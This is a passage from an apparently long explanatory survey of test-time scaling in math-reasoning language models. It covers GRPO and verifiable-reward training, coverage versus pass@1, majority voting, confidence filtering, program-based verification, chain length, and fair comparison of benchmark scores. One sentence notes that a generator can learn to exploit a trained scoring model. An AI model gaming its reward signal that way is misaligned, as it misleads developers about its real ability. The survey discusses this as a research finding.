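When the correct answers to the practice problems are available, the reward no longer depends on a vote. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced a widely used algorithm for this kind of training, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of solutions to one problem, and each solution i gets a reward rᵢ. The algorithm compares it with the rest of the group:

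advantage of solution i = (rᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose two of eight solutions are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct solutions and lowers it for tokens in the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantages. Limits on each update keep the model from changing too much at once.

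The older algorithm PPO trains an additional model, usually about as large as the generator, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computation. If all eight solutions are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 questions with 64 samples each, or 9.2 million solutions per pass. The model had already learned from written solutions. The new training raised its single-call accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. A vote over 64 samples from the trained model reached 60.9% on MATH. That is 9.2 points above its single-call accuracy, almost twice the 4.9 points gained from the training.

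The rewards in *DeepSeekMath* came from a trained scoring model, which a generator can learn to exploit. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's report on its later model, DeepSeek-R1, as saying that the company gave up neural scoring models in large-scale training for that reason. A simple program can instead compare the final answer with the answer key, which researchers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). DeepSeek also applied RLVR directly to a base model, which has only learned to predict text, without first showing it written solutions. The finished R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks.

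### Does the training add ability?

RLVR raises pass@1, but researchers disagree over whether it teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more likely to produce solutions it could already find with enough samples. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing coverage before and after training. If training adds ability, the trained model should solve more problems than the base model even when both have hundreds of attempts.

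In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from a set named Omni-MATH. The scores, in percent, were:

| Training steps | New Omni-MATH problems, pass@1 | Same, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | Same, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

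Single-call accuracy almost tripled on the new Omni-MATH problems, while coverage fell by 5 points. With other models too, including some with 32 billion parameters, the trained version was ahead with few samples, but the base version overtook it with tens or hundreds. On AIME 2024, the base Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

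The base model's coverage does not seem to come from lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues removed AIME problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, and the pattern stayed the same. They then read the solutions to problems that the base model rarely solved. After they excluded one unclear case, five of the remaining six problems had at least one solution with valid reasoning.

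The size of the pass@1 gains is less certain than their direction. Yue and colleagues report 34.5% on MATH-500 for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, while Zuo and colleagues report 60.5% at the same sampling temperature. Differences in prompts, length limits or answer extraction probably account for the gap. The improvement to 76.3% would be 16 points from the higher score, instead of 42 from the lower one. In such experiments, the model may partly just be learning how to present an answer.

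Coverage can fall because training rarely rewards correct solutions to problems that the base model seldom solves. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, 256 samples have a 92% chance of including a correct solution. Yue and colleagues trained with eight samples per problem, which have a 92% chance of including none. If updates on other problems reduce the success rate to 0.1%, coverage of this problem at 256 samples drops to 23%, while its pass@1 falls by less than one percentage point. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts that the losses fall mainly on such rarely solved problems, because the model can settle on a wrong approach before it has sampled a correct one.

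*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) gives a simple formula for the gains. If training multiplies a problem's success rate p by 1 + ε, then

pass@N ≈ 1 − (1 − (1 + ε)p)ᴺ.

With ε = 0.5, a success rate of 10% becomes 15%, but pass@512 was already almost 100%. A success rate of 0.1% becomes 0.15%, which barely changes pass@1 but raises pass@512 from 40% to 54%. To improve coverage, training has to make rare correct solutions more likely. In that paper's experiments on formal proofs, GRPO improved pass@1 to pass@16 considerably, but the benefit shrank as the number of samples grew.

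The main reply is that a fall in total coverage can hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, on both math validation problems and a separate benchmark, while other problems stopped being solvable. Total coverage fell because these losses increasingly offset the gains.

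A model that fails 256 times may still be able to solve the problem, though. With a success rate of 0.1%, it fails all 256 attempts 77% of the time, and it might succeed in another 256 without any training. A second experiment in the same paper is more convincing. Updating the model only on the hardest group of problems raised its pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, which chance successes on a few selected problems would not explain.

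*SofT-GRPO* (2025) also reports a training method that avoids the crossover. The model trained with ordinary GRPO fell behind the untrained model as the number of samples grew, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the one trained with the new method stayed ahead on AIME 2024 from 16 to 1,024 samples. The test used only 30 problems and one 1.5-billion-parameter model.

A model can also become able to solve new problems by getting more reliable at steps it already knows. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that success rates shrink exponentially with the length of a solution. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each right 70% of the time, it solves the problem in 0.08% of attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds in 12%. The model has learned no new kind of step, but a few dozen samples will now usually include a correct solution to a problem it almost never solved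 before.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also supports the narrower view. It concludes that training changes which outputs a model produces, but not how the model internally represents arithmetic errors. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes a middle position. It concludes that training mostly makes correct solutions more frequent on problems the base model already solves, but may produce new behavior on problems near the limit of the model's ability.

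Much of the disagreement is about how many attempts a model can take and still count as able to solve a problem. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with unlimited samples the base model could solve every problem. With 256 samples, the tested forms of RLVR often reduce coverage, but the results with restricted updates suggest that this is not inevitable. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer or larger training runs would change the outcome.

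Learning from a stronger model, by contrast, can raise coverage. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions had clearly higher coverage than its base model at every number of samples. Orca-Math's first round of training also used a stronger model's solutions, so its gains may include solutions that Mistral-7B would practically never have found.

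A loss of coverage does no direct harm with one call per problem, but it matters if a good verifier will choose among many samples. In the Omni-MATH experiment, training from step 150 to step 450 raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. The later model is therefore the better choice for a single call, but the earlier one produces at least one correct solution for more problems when a verifier has many samples to choose from.

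## Do voting and verification still help reasoning models?

Voting still helps reasoning models on problems that they solve only some of the time. A model that answers 98% of a test correctly can gain at most 2 points, but on recent math contests voting adds roughly 4 to 15 points to the accuracy of open-weight reasoning models. Further checks help most when they add information that the model's own samples lack, such as the result of running a program. If the number of tokens is fixed, the evidence favors letting each chain of reasoning finish and using any remaining tokens for more samples.

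### Tests with little left to gain

Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500. The model scored 98% with one solution per problem, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. Generating 15 solutions instead of one took about 15 times as many tokens and added 1.6 points, or one more correct answer for every 875 extra solutions. Going from one solution to three took about 170 extra solutions per additional correct answer, while going from three to 15 took 3,000.

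These figures rest on very few problems. If the test used 250, Loo's 1.6-point figure for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite amounts to four problems. Loo also had a second model read all the solutions and choose the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, so a true majority vote might have scored differently.

Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 rose until about ten samples and fell slightly after 15. Chance or errors by the model that combined the solutions are the more likely causes of the decline. Loo attributes it to extra samples adding mistakes to problems the model already solves reliably, but those mistakes would hardly affect a plain count, because a few more wrong answers cannot outvote a large correct majority. In Althoubi's experiments, described below, voting gave the wrong answer on at most 0.2% of the problems that a model mostly got right.

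Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, tried majority voting with four models on 100 GSM8K problems. The scores, in percent, were:

| Model | 1 sample | 5 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 90 | 86 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81 | 86 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98 | 99 | 98 |

Only GPT-5.2's gain with five samples is statistically significant (p = 0.031). Eight independent comparisons would produce at least one significant result by chance about a third of the time.

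The single-sample scores are also suspiciously low, since earlier frontier models solved over 95% of GSM8K. Mehta limited each solution to 1,024 tokens and used a program that took the last number in the text when it found no clearly marked answer, so some of the errors may be unfinished solutions or misread answers. Claude's score of 74.3% is impossible on exactly 100 problems, so its results probably leave some problems out. The study is weak evidence that voting helps GPT-5.2 and even weaker evidence that it harms Claude.

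### Do reasoning models repeat the same mistakes?

Majority voting depends on a model's wrong answers differing from one another, and training a model to reason might make them more alike. A reasoning model and an ordinary one usually also differ in size and training data, so comparing them doesn't settle whether this happens. Alibaba's Qwen3 models avoid this problem because a user can turn the long chain of reasoning on or off without changing the model's parameters.

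Althoubi used this switch with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, taking eight samples per problem in each mode. The tests were MATH-500, 90 AIME problems, 83 problems from the easier AMC contest, and two multiple-choice sets, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

The study measures how alike the mistakes are with a collision index, the probability that two randomly chosen wrong samples for the same problem give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, then

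C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

Suppose three of eight samples for the problem about Henry's bike ride give the correct answer, 25, and five are wrong:

| The five wrong answers | Collision index | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 45, 35, 50 | 2/20 = 0.1 | 25 wins, 3 votes to 2 |
| 40, 40, 40, 40, 45 | 12/20 = 0.6 | 40 wins, 4 votes to 3 |

The average index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons:

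| Test | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Reasoning may remove the easier errors, so that the two averages cover different problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The index was again higher with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough problems. Many of the individual differences are uncertain, especially on the math tests, where Qwen3 made few errors with reasoning on. Their consistent direction is stronger evidence than any single difference, but it comes from only two models in one family.

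More similar mistakes should make voting less useful. On MATH-500, voting did add fewer points with reasoning on, but it removed about the same share of the errors:

| Model and mode | One sample | Vote over 8 | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 84.4% | 89.4% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 94.8% | 96.4% | 31% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 85.4% | 89.8% | 30% |
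| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 95.8% | 97.0% | 29% |

Althoubi also tested two other reasoning models and two other ordinary ones. Averaged over all four models of each kind, voting removed 25% of the errors on MATH-500 in both groups. On AIME, where the reasoning models had more room to improve, they gained 9.2 points from voting and the ordinary models gained 4.7.

Althoubi's explanation is that reasoning makes mistakes more alike but also leaves fewer problems on which the similarity matters. If at least half of the samples are correct, the correct answer almost always wins, however the mistakes are distributed. Qwen3-8B got fewer than half of its samples right on 80% of the AIME problems with reasoning off, and on 17% with reasoning on.

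When only one to three of the eight samples were correct, the vote found the right answer on 9.8% of problems with reasoning models and 14.4% with ordinary ones. The lower rate is consistent with reasoning models repeating the same wrong answer more often, but the difference could be due to chance because reasoning models had too few such problems to measure it well.

### Does it help to favor confident solutions?

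Weighting votes by the model's own probabilities did not help PaLM. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence in newer models, using signals such as token probabilities, the length of the solution and the model's own judgment of its answer. Across eight models and five tests, none of the 280 comparisons with a plain vote showed a significant improvement after a correction for the number of comparisons. Without the correction, only five had p-values below 0.05, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance.

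Weighted and plain votes agreed 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. When Althoubi fitted a rule that combined six signals, a high probability for the answer tokens counted in favor of Qwen3-8B's answer with reasoning off but against it with reasoning on.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, report much better results. Their method, DeepConf, measures confidence at each token from the probabilities of the k most likely candidates:

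confidence = −(1/k) Σⱼ log P(candidate j).

Confidence is high when one candidate has nearly all the probability, because the others' very low probabilities have large negative logarithms. With k = 2, probabilities of 99% and 1% give a confidence of 2.3, while 50% each gives 0.7. Fu and colleagues average confidence over parts of a solution, because an average over the whole text can hide a short stretch where the reasoning breaks down. One version uses only the last 2,048 tokens.

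They then keep the most confident 10% of the samples and take a weighted vote among those. The table shows accuracy in percent with 512 samples, of which about 51 remain after filtering. DeepSeek-8B is a Qwen3 model trained on solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1. HMMT is the student tournament described in the first section.

| Model and test | One sample | Plain vote | Weighted vote, all samples | Weighted vote, most confident 10% |
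|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 71.7 | 80.1 | 80.0 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2025 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, HMMT 2025 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

The weighted vote over all samples averages confidence over each whole solution, while the filtered vote averages it over the last 2,048 tokens. Weighting all samples added at most 0.4 points in any of Fu and colleagues' tests, which agrees with Althoubi's finding. The gains come from discarding samples. Althoubi did not test this, and it would make little sense with only eight samples.

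Discarding low-confidence samples can change the winning answer even when weighting votes by confidence does not. Suppose 300 of 512 samples give the same wrong answer with an average weight of 1.0, and the other 212 give the right answer with an average weight of 1.1. The weighted totals are 300 and about 233, so the wrong answer still wins. But if 30 of the 51 samples with the highest confidence are right, the right answer wins when only those 51 are counted.

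Filtering fails when the model is most confident in a wrong answer. It lowered accuracy in three of the 12 combinations of a model and a math contest, including a loss of 4 points for gpt-oss-120b on HMMT. Keeping the top 90% was safer, but usually left accuracy close to that of a plain vote.

The headline score of 99.9% also comes from the best-performing of several filtering rules on a test of 30 problems. Fu and colleagues averaged the score over 64 repetitions, so it depends less on which samples they drew, but it still depends just as much on which problems the test contains. Someone with a new set of problems would not know in advance which rule would work best.

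One version of DeepConf also saves tokens. It first generates 16 complete solutions and uses them to set a confidence threshold. It then cuts off any later solution whose confidence falls below the threshold, and stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the weighted votes. With gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, this used 85% fewer tokens than a fixed vote over 512 samples, and accuracy was 97.9%, compared with 97.1% for the fixed vote. Part of the saving comes from stopping when the samples agree, as Adaptive-Consistency does.

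Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, report gains from another weighting rule, which favors solutions with less uncertain token probabilities. It beat a plain vote over six samples in all six comparisons, but the gain in each of the four AIME comparisons was 3.3 or 3.4 points, or one problem out of 30. A plain vote remains the better-supported choice with a few samples, and filtering is worth testing with hundreds.

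### Can further checks correct a wrong vote?

Confidence scores only rearrange the answers a model has already given. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, studied what happens when new attempts can replace the winner of a vote. They tested three open-weight reasoning models on 150 problems from five contests held in 2025 and 2026. The models were an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions (R1-8B), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Qwen3-30B.

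Averaged over the three models, a majority vote over 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one sample was right 87.7% of the time (the coverage). A perfect verifier choosing among the same samples could therefore add 9.3 points. In the other 12.3% of cases, no sample had the correct answer, so only a new attempt could help.

Ma and Zhang generated eight new attempts and replaced the original answer if at least k of them agreed on a different one. The attempts were either new solutions from the same model or programs that the model wrote and a computer ran. With k = 5, the new solutions raised accuracy by 0.7 points and the programs by 2.1. Per 100 cases, the programs corrected 2.8 wrong answers and spoiled 0.7 right ones. With k = 6, they corrected 2.6 and spoiled none. Both methods used eight attempts, so the programs' advantage does not come just from making more calls.

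The new attempts behaved differently when the original vote was wrong. This table shows what happened with k = 5, including attempts by a more accurate second model:

| New attempts | At least 5 chose the same wrong answer as the vote | At least 5 chose another answer | Fewer than 5 agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions by the same model | 31% | 5% | 65% |
| Programs by the same model | 11% | 20% | 70% |
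| Solutions by a more accurate model | 17% | 41% | 42% |

When a model made a mistake, further solutions from the same model often repeated it, while programs repeated it about a third as often. A program can try every case or do exact arithmetic where a written solution takes a shortcut. However, running a program doesn't check whether it represents the problem correctly, and many programs failed to produce a usable answer.

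In a smaller test with gpt-oss-20b, Ma and Zhang compared running programs with asking the model to predict the same programs' output. Running them raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while predicting their output changed no answers. This suggests that the improvement depends on running the code, but the evidence is not firm because the gain came from only five distinct problems.

They also tried verification in earlier experiments with a somewhat different procedure. When each model judged its own five leading answers, a strict rule for replacing the winner gained only 0.1 points. Using a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to judge R1-8B's answers gained 4.9 points on one set of problems but lost 1.1 on another. These results suggest that prompting a reasoning model to check its own answers adds little. A well-trained verifier might still help, such as the small one that Montgomery and colleagues combined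 with votes from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

A second model can correct more mistakes, but the fair comparison is with using the better model alone. Each combination below takes 16 samples from a first model and eight from a second, with k = 5. Accuracy is in percent:

| First model and second model | Combination (24 samples) | Better model alone, 16 samples | Better model alone, 8 samples |
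|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B and gpt-oss-20b | 76.7 | 81.3 | 78.0 |
| R1-8B and Qwen3-30B | 83.6 | 84.2 | 84.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B | 86.0 | 84.2 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3-30B and gpt-oss-20b | 84.2 | 84.2 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3-30B and R1-8B | 82.7 | 84.2 | 84.0 |

Adding Qwen3-30B to R1-8B raised accuracy by 14 points over R1-8B alone, but eight samples from Qwen3-30B alone did as well as all 24 samples together. The only combination that scored higher than its better model alone was gpt-oss-20b followed by Qwen3-30B, and its 1.8-point lead could be due to chance. For someone with access to both models, a vote with the more accurate one is a reasonable first choice.

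### One long chain or several shorter ones?

A reasoning model can use extra tokens on a longer chain of reasoning or on more samples. Experiments have produced conflicting results on which is better, largely because they used different methods to lengthen or shorten the chains.

In Althoubi's measurements on MATH-500, one long reasoning chain scored higher than a vote over several short solutions and used fewer tokens. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 1,200 tokens per solution, so a vote over eight solutions used about 9,600 tokens, and it scored 89.4%. With reasoning on, a single solution averaged 5,251 tokens and scored 94.8%. For Qwen3-32B, the vote scored 89.8% using about 7,000 tokens, and the single long chain scored 95.8% using about 4,400.

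*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) similarly found that voting helped much less than reasoning on a task that requires many steps in a fixed order. Gemma 3 models answered without reasoning, with enough votes to match the token count of a chain of reasoning, and the votes helped only slightly. Later steps in such a task depend on the results of earlier ones, so the work cannot be divided among separate short attempts.

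Extending a chain after the model has finished can raise accuracy at first and then lower it. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Thinking More always Help?* with three reasoning models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Whenever a model tried to end its reasoning, a program added the word "Wait" to make it continue. On GSM8K, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% at its normal length of 385 tokens to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000.

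Those 16,000 tokens are enough for about 40 chains of normal length. A majority vote over such chains scored about 92%, 22 points more than the single extended chain. This shows that forcing a model to keep reasoning can waste tokens, but not that long reasoning is harmful when the model needs it. The test also used small models and GSM8K problems, which rarely need long chains.

Another way to continue is to ask the model for a new solution after it has answered. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared up to eight successive answers with a vote over the same number of independent samples on AIME 2025, using Qwen3-14B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The independent samples gave better results.

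Gu and colleagues tested three explanations:

- **The vote itself.** Taking a vote over the successive answers did not make them more accurate overall, so the missing vote does not explain the gap.
- **The longer input.** On programming problems, adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before the question had no clear effect on Gemini's accuracy.
- **Less variety.** A model that could see its earlier answers reasoned much less and often repeated itself. On one AIME problem with the answer 735, Qwen3-14B gave 147 twice in a row with almost the same steps.

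Lack of variety is therefore the best-supported explanation. But the comparison gave both methods the same number of solutions rather than tokens. The successive solutions were shorter, so an equal-token comparison would be somewhat more favorable to them.

Sharma and Chopra did match the token limits and found the opposite. They compared three, six or nine independent chains with the same number of successive attempts, each of which could build on earlier ones. The successive attempts scored higher in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was for Qwen3-235B with six chains on AIME 2025, where the successive attempts scored 76.7% and the independent chains scored 30.0%.

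The likely reason is the 4,096-token limit on every chain. An independent chain that reaches the limit may end without an answer, while a successive attempt can continue from earlier work. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), three of six recent models scored 0% on AIME with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. One of them, Qwen3-Next-80B, scored 69.2% on MATH-500 with the same limit, because those problems need shorter chains.

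Other scores fit this explanation. In Sharma and Chopra's test, gpt-oss-120b scored only 56.7% on AIME 2025 with nine independent chains, while a single full-length sample from the same model scored 91.8% in Fu and colleagues' tests. The two studies ran the model with different settings, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Sharma and Chopra's result is stronger evidence that cutting chains short lowers accuracy than that successive attempts work better in general.

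*ParaThinker* (2025) offers a reason to start several chains even when one could continue. A model's first few tokens can commit it to a poor approach, which it then fails to leave. The paper reports that majority voting with the same token budget could match the accuracy at which a single self-correcting chain leveled off. The paper's own method trains a model to follow several lines of reasoning within one call.

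These results are consistent if a problem requires a chain of a certain length, which differs by model and problem. Lengthening the chain helps more than adding another sample until the chain reaches that length, after which another sample helps more. Qwen3-8B's chains averaged about 16,000 tokens on AIME, so a budget of 32,000 tokens is enough for about two complete chains.

Two chains are not enough for a useful vote. Suppose each is correct with probability p and a random draw settles disagreements. Both are correct with probability p², and exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1 − p), in which case the draw picks it half the time. The total is

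p² + p(1 − p) = p,

the same as for one sample. A vote can improve accuracy only from the third complete chain, which takes about 48,000 tokens in this example.

Users of current models can often choose the amount of reasoning directly instead of adding instructions to continue. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) lists five levels for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, from no reasoning to extra high. Each answer takes one call at any level, so a user can raise the level, take more samples or do both.

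### Harder contests and proofs

Voting can add little to the best current models' scores on short-answer contests, where even older open-weight models now come close to full marks. It can help more on harder problems, and for gpt-oss-120b a plain vote added 14 points on HMMT 2025, compared with 5 on AIME 2025.

Many harder problems ask for a proof, and a majority vote cannot choose among proofs because two correct ones rarely have the same text. Something has to judge them, such as a verifier or, if the proofs are in a formal language, a proof checker. A model can also check its own work within a longer attempt. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), for example, GPT-5.5 and three other models write proofs with a total budget of 1.6 million output tokens. The model can spend the whole budget on one attempt that it repeatedly criticizes and revises, or divide it among up to eight independent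 attempts. Even with eight, each attempt has 200,000 tokens, about 50 times the limit in Sharma and Chopra's experiment, so dividing the budget no longer means leaving solutions unfinished.

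## How should scores from different numbers of samples be compared?

Two scores are directly comparable when both systems use the same number of model calls per problem and choose their answers in the same way. If the numbers of calls differ, the comparison is still informative when the system with fewer calls scores higher. Small differences often mean little even between directly comparable scores, because they can result from chance, mistakes in the answer key or differences in grading.

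### A table that mixes votes, verifiers and single solutions

In *TinyGSM*, Liu and colleagues compiled a table of GSM8K scores from many papers, and Mitra and colleagues reprinted it with their own Orca-Math added. Labels such as maj1@8 (a vote over eight samples) and verify48@1 (a verifier's choice among 48) show how each system chose its answers. Some of the entries are below. WizardMath and MetaMath are Llama-2 models with extra training in mathematics.

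| System | Solutions per problem | Choice of answer | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | none | 14.6 |
| WizardMath-7B | 1 | none | 54.9 |
| MetaMath-7B | 1 | none | 66.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | majority vote | 52.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 32 | majority vote | 86.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | none | 77.4 |
| *TinyGSM*, 1.3B | 1 | none | 68.2 |
| *TinyGSM*, 1.3B | 48 | verifier | 81.5 |
| Guided search, Mistral-7B | about 100 | verifier | 84.7 |
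| Orca-Math, 7B | 1 | none | 86.8 |

WizardMath and MetaMath can be compared fairly because both started from the same model and gave one solution per problem. The 11.6-point gap between them therefore reflects their training. The two *TinyGSM* rows are also comparable, and choosing among 48 solutions with a verifier added 13.3 points.

Orca-Math, with one solution per problem, scored about the same as Gemini Pro did with a majority vote over 32. Voting usually raises a model's average score on GSM8K, so Gemini Pro would probably have scored lower with one solution. This advantage for Gemini Pro makes Orca-Math's result more impressive.

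The comparison between *TinyGSM* and GPT-3.5 has the opposite problem. The smaller system scored 81.5%, 4.1 points higher than GPT-3.5, but it chose among 48 solutions while GPT-3.5 gave one. With one solution each, GPT-3.5 was 9.2 points ahead. In the tests of stopping rules described earlier, voting over 40 GPT-3.5-Turbo samples gave 82.7% and 85.7%, both above the smaller system's score. Those tests used different prompts, but they suggest that GPT-3.5 would also lead if both systems could use many samples.

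The comparison between Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B is also unequal, because Mistral-7B's score uses eight votes. But the extra samples are unlikely to explain all of the 37.6-point gap, since voting added at most about 18 points on GSM8K in the experiments covered earlier.

The rows differ in more than the number of samples. The GPT-3.5 and *TinyGSM* models wrote programs, while the others wrote prose. Liu and colleagues measured the GPT-3.5 score themselves and marked it with an asterisk that the reprinted table leaves out.

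### Three scores for o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, gives both single-sample scores and votes over 64 samples, which it calls consensus. In percent:

| Model | AIME 2024, one sample | AIME 2024, 64 votes | GPQA Diamond, one sample | GPQA Diamond, 64 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 | 50.6 | 56.1 |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 56.7 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
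| o1 | 74.4 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 78.0 |

On AIME, o1 reached 93% when a trained scoring model ranked 1,000 samples per problem. That is one of o1's three AIME scores, which span almost 19 points.

OpenAI's bar chart shows each model's single-sample score as a solid bar and the gain from majority voting as a shaded extension, so readers can compare its models on either measure. The choice of measure matters on GPQA Diamond, where o1 leads o1-preview by 4 points with one sample but does not lead with majority voting.

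The text is less clear than the chart. Its opening paragraph places o1 among the top 500 students in the United States on the AIME, without mentioning samples. A later passage bases that ranking on a score of 13.9 out of 15, which o1 reached using the 1,000 samples and the scoring model. With one sample per problem, o1 averaged 11.1.

### The dispute over Grok 3

In February 2025, xAI announced the reasoning models Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports that Grok 3 scored 93.3% on AIME 2025 with a vote over 64 samples. xAI's chart put the voted scores next to competitors' single-sample scores, including those of OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting. An OpenAI employee called the comparison misleading, and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied that OpenAI had published similar charts.

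Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) also gives the single-sample scores. The o3-mini figure comes from MathArena, a site that tests models on recent contests.

| Model | AIME 2025, one sample | AIME 2025, 64 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | not given |

When each model gets one sample, their order is the reverse of that in xAI's chart. Without the missing score, we can't tell which model does best with 64 votes. OpenAI's o1 chart also included majority-vote scores, but it compared only OpenAI's own models and showed both single-sample and majority-vote scores for each, so Babuschkin's reply is only partly right.

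A page with many scores should state the number of samples for each one. xAI's announcement gives 95.8% for Grok 3 mini on AIME 2024 in a sentence that does not mention voting. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, a summary of the release, describes the computation behind the reasoning scores as large but unspecified.

### How much of a difference is chance?

A test is a sample of the problems someone could have asked, so a score would change somewhat with a different set. If a system solves a share p of n problems, the standard error of its score is

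√( p(1 − p) / n ),

and the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times that. For a score of 85%, the margins are:

| Test | Problems | Value of one problem | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.08 points | ±1.9 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.2 points | ±3.1 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.5 points | ±5.0 points |
| AIME, one year | 30 | 3.3 points | ±12.8 points |

Orca-Math scored 86.8% on GSM8K and the guided search scored 84.7%, with standard errors of 0.93 and 0.99 points. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.93² + 0.99²) = 1.36 points, so the 2.1-point gap is about 1.5 standard errors. Two equally accurate systems would differ by at least that much about 12% of the time.

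The results are not independent, because both systems were tested on the same problems, many of which were probably hard for both. A better method is to compare the systems only on the problems that exactly one of them solved. Orca-Math solved about 28 more problems than the guided search. If there were 100 such problems, the split would be 64 to 36, and the difference would be 28/√100 = 2.8 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. If there were 300, the split would be 164 to 136, and the difference would be only 1.6 standard errors. Total scores do not show which case applies, so comparisons are much more useful when researchers publish the result for every problem.

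On AIME, even large gaps can be due to chance. Grok 3's voted score is 6.7 points above o3-mini's single-sample score, and its single-sample score is 9.3 points below it. Both gaps are under one standard error if the scores are treated as independent results on 30 problems. The dispute was about which measure to use, but neither could have reliably shown which model was better at contest mathematics in general.

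Scores on subsets of a test are even noisier. On the biology questions in GPQA Diamond, majority voting scored 73.7% with o1-preview and 68.4% with o1. Those figures match 14 and 13 correct answers out of 19, so the 5.3-point gap is probably a single question.

### Averaging many samples is different from voting

Researchers often run a model many times on a small test and report the average as pass@1. This reduces the noise from random sampling but not the noise from having few problems. If each problem gets k samples, the squared standard error is

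( V + S/k ) / n,

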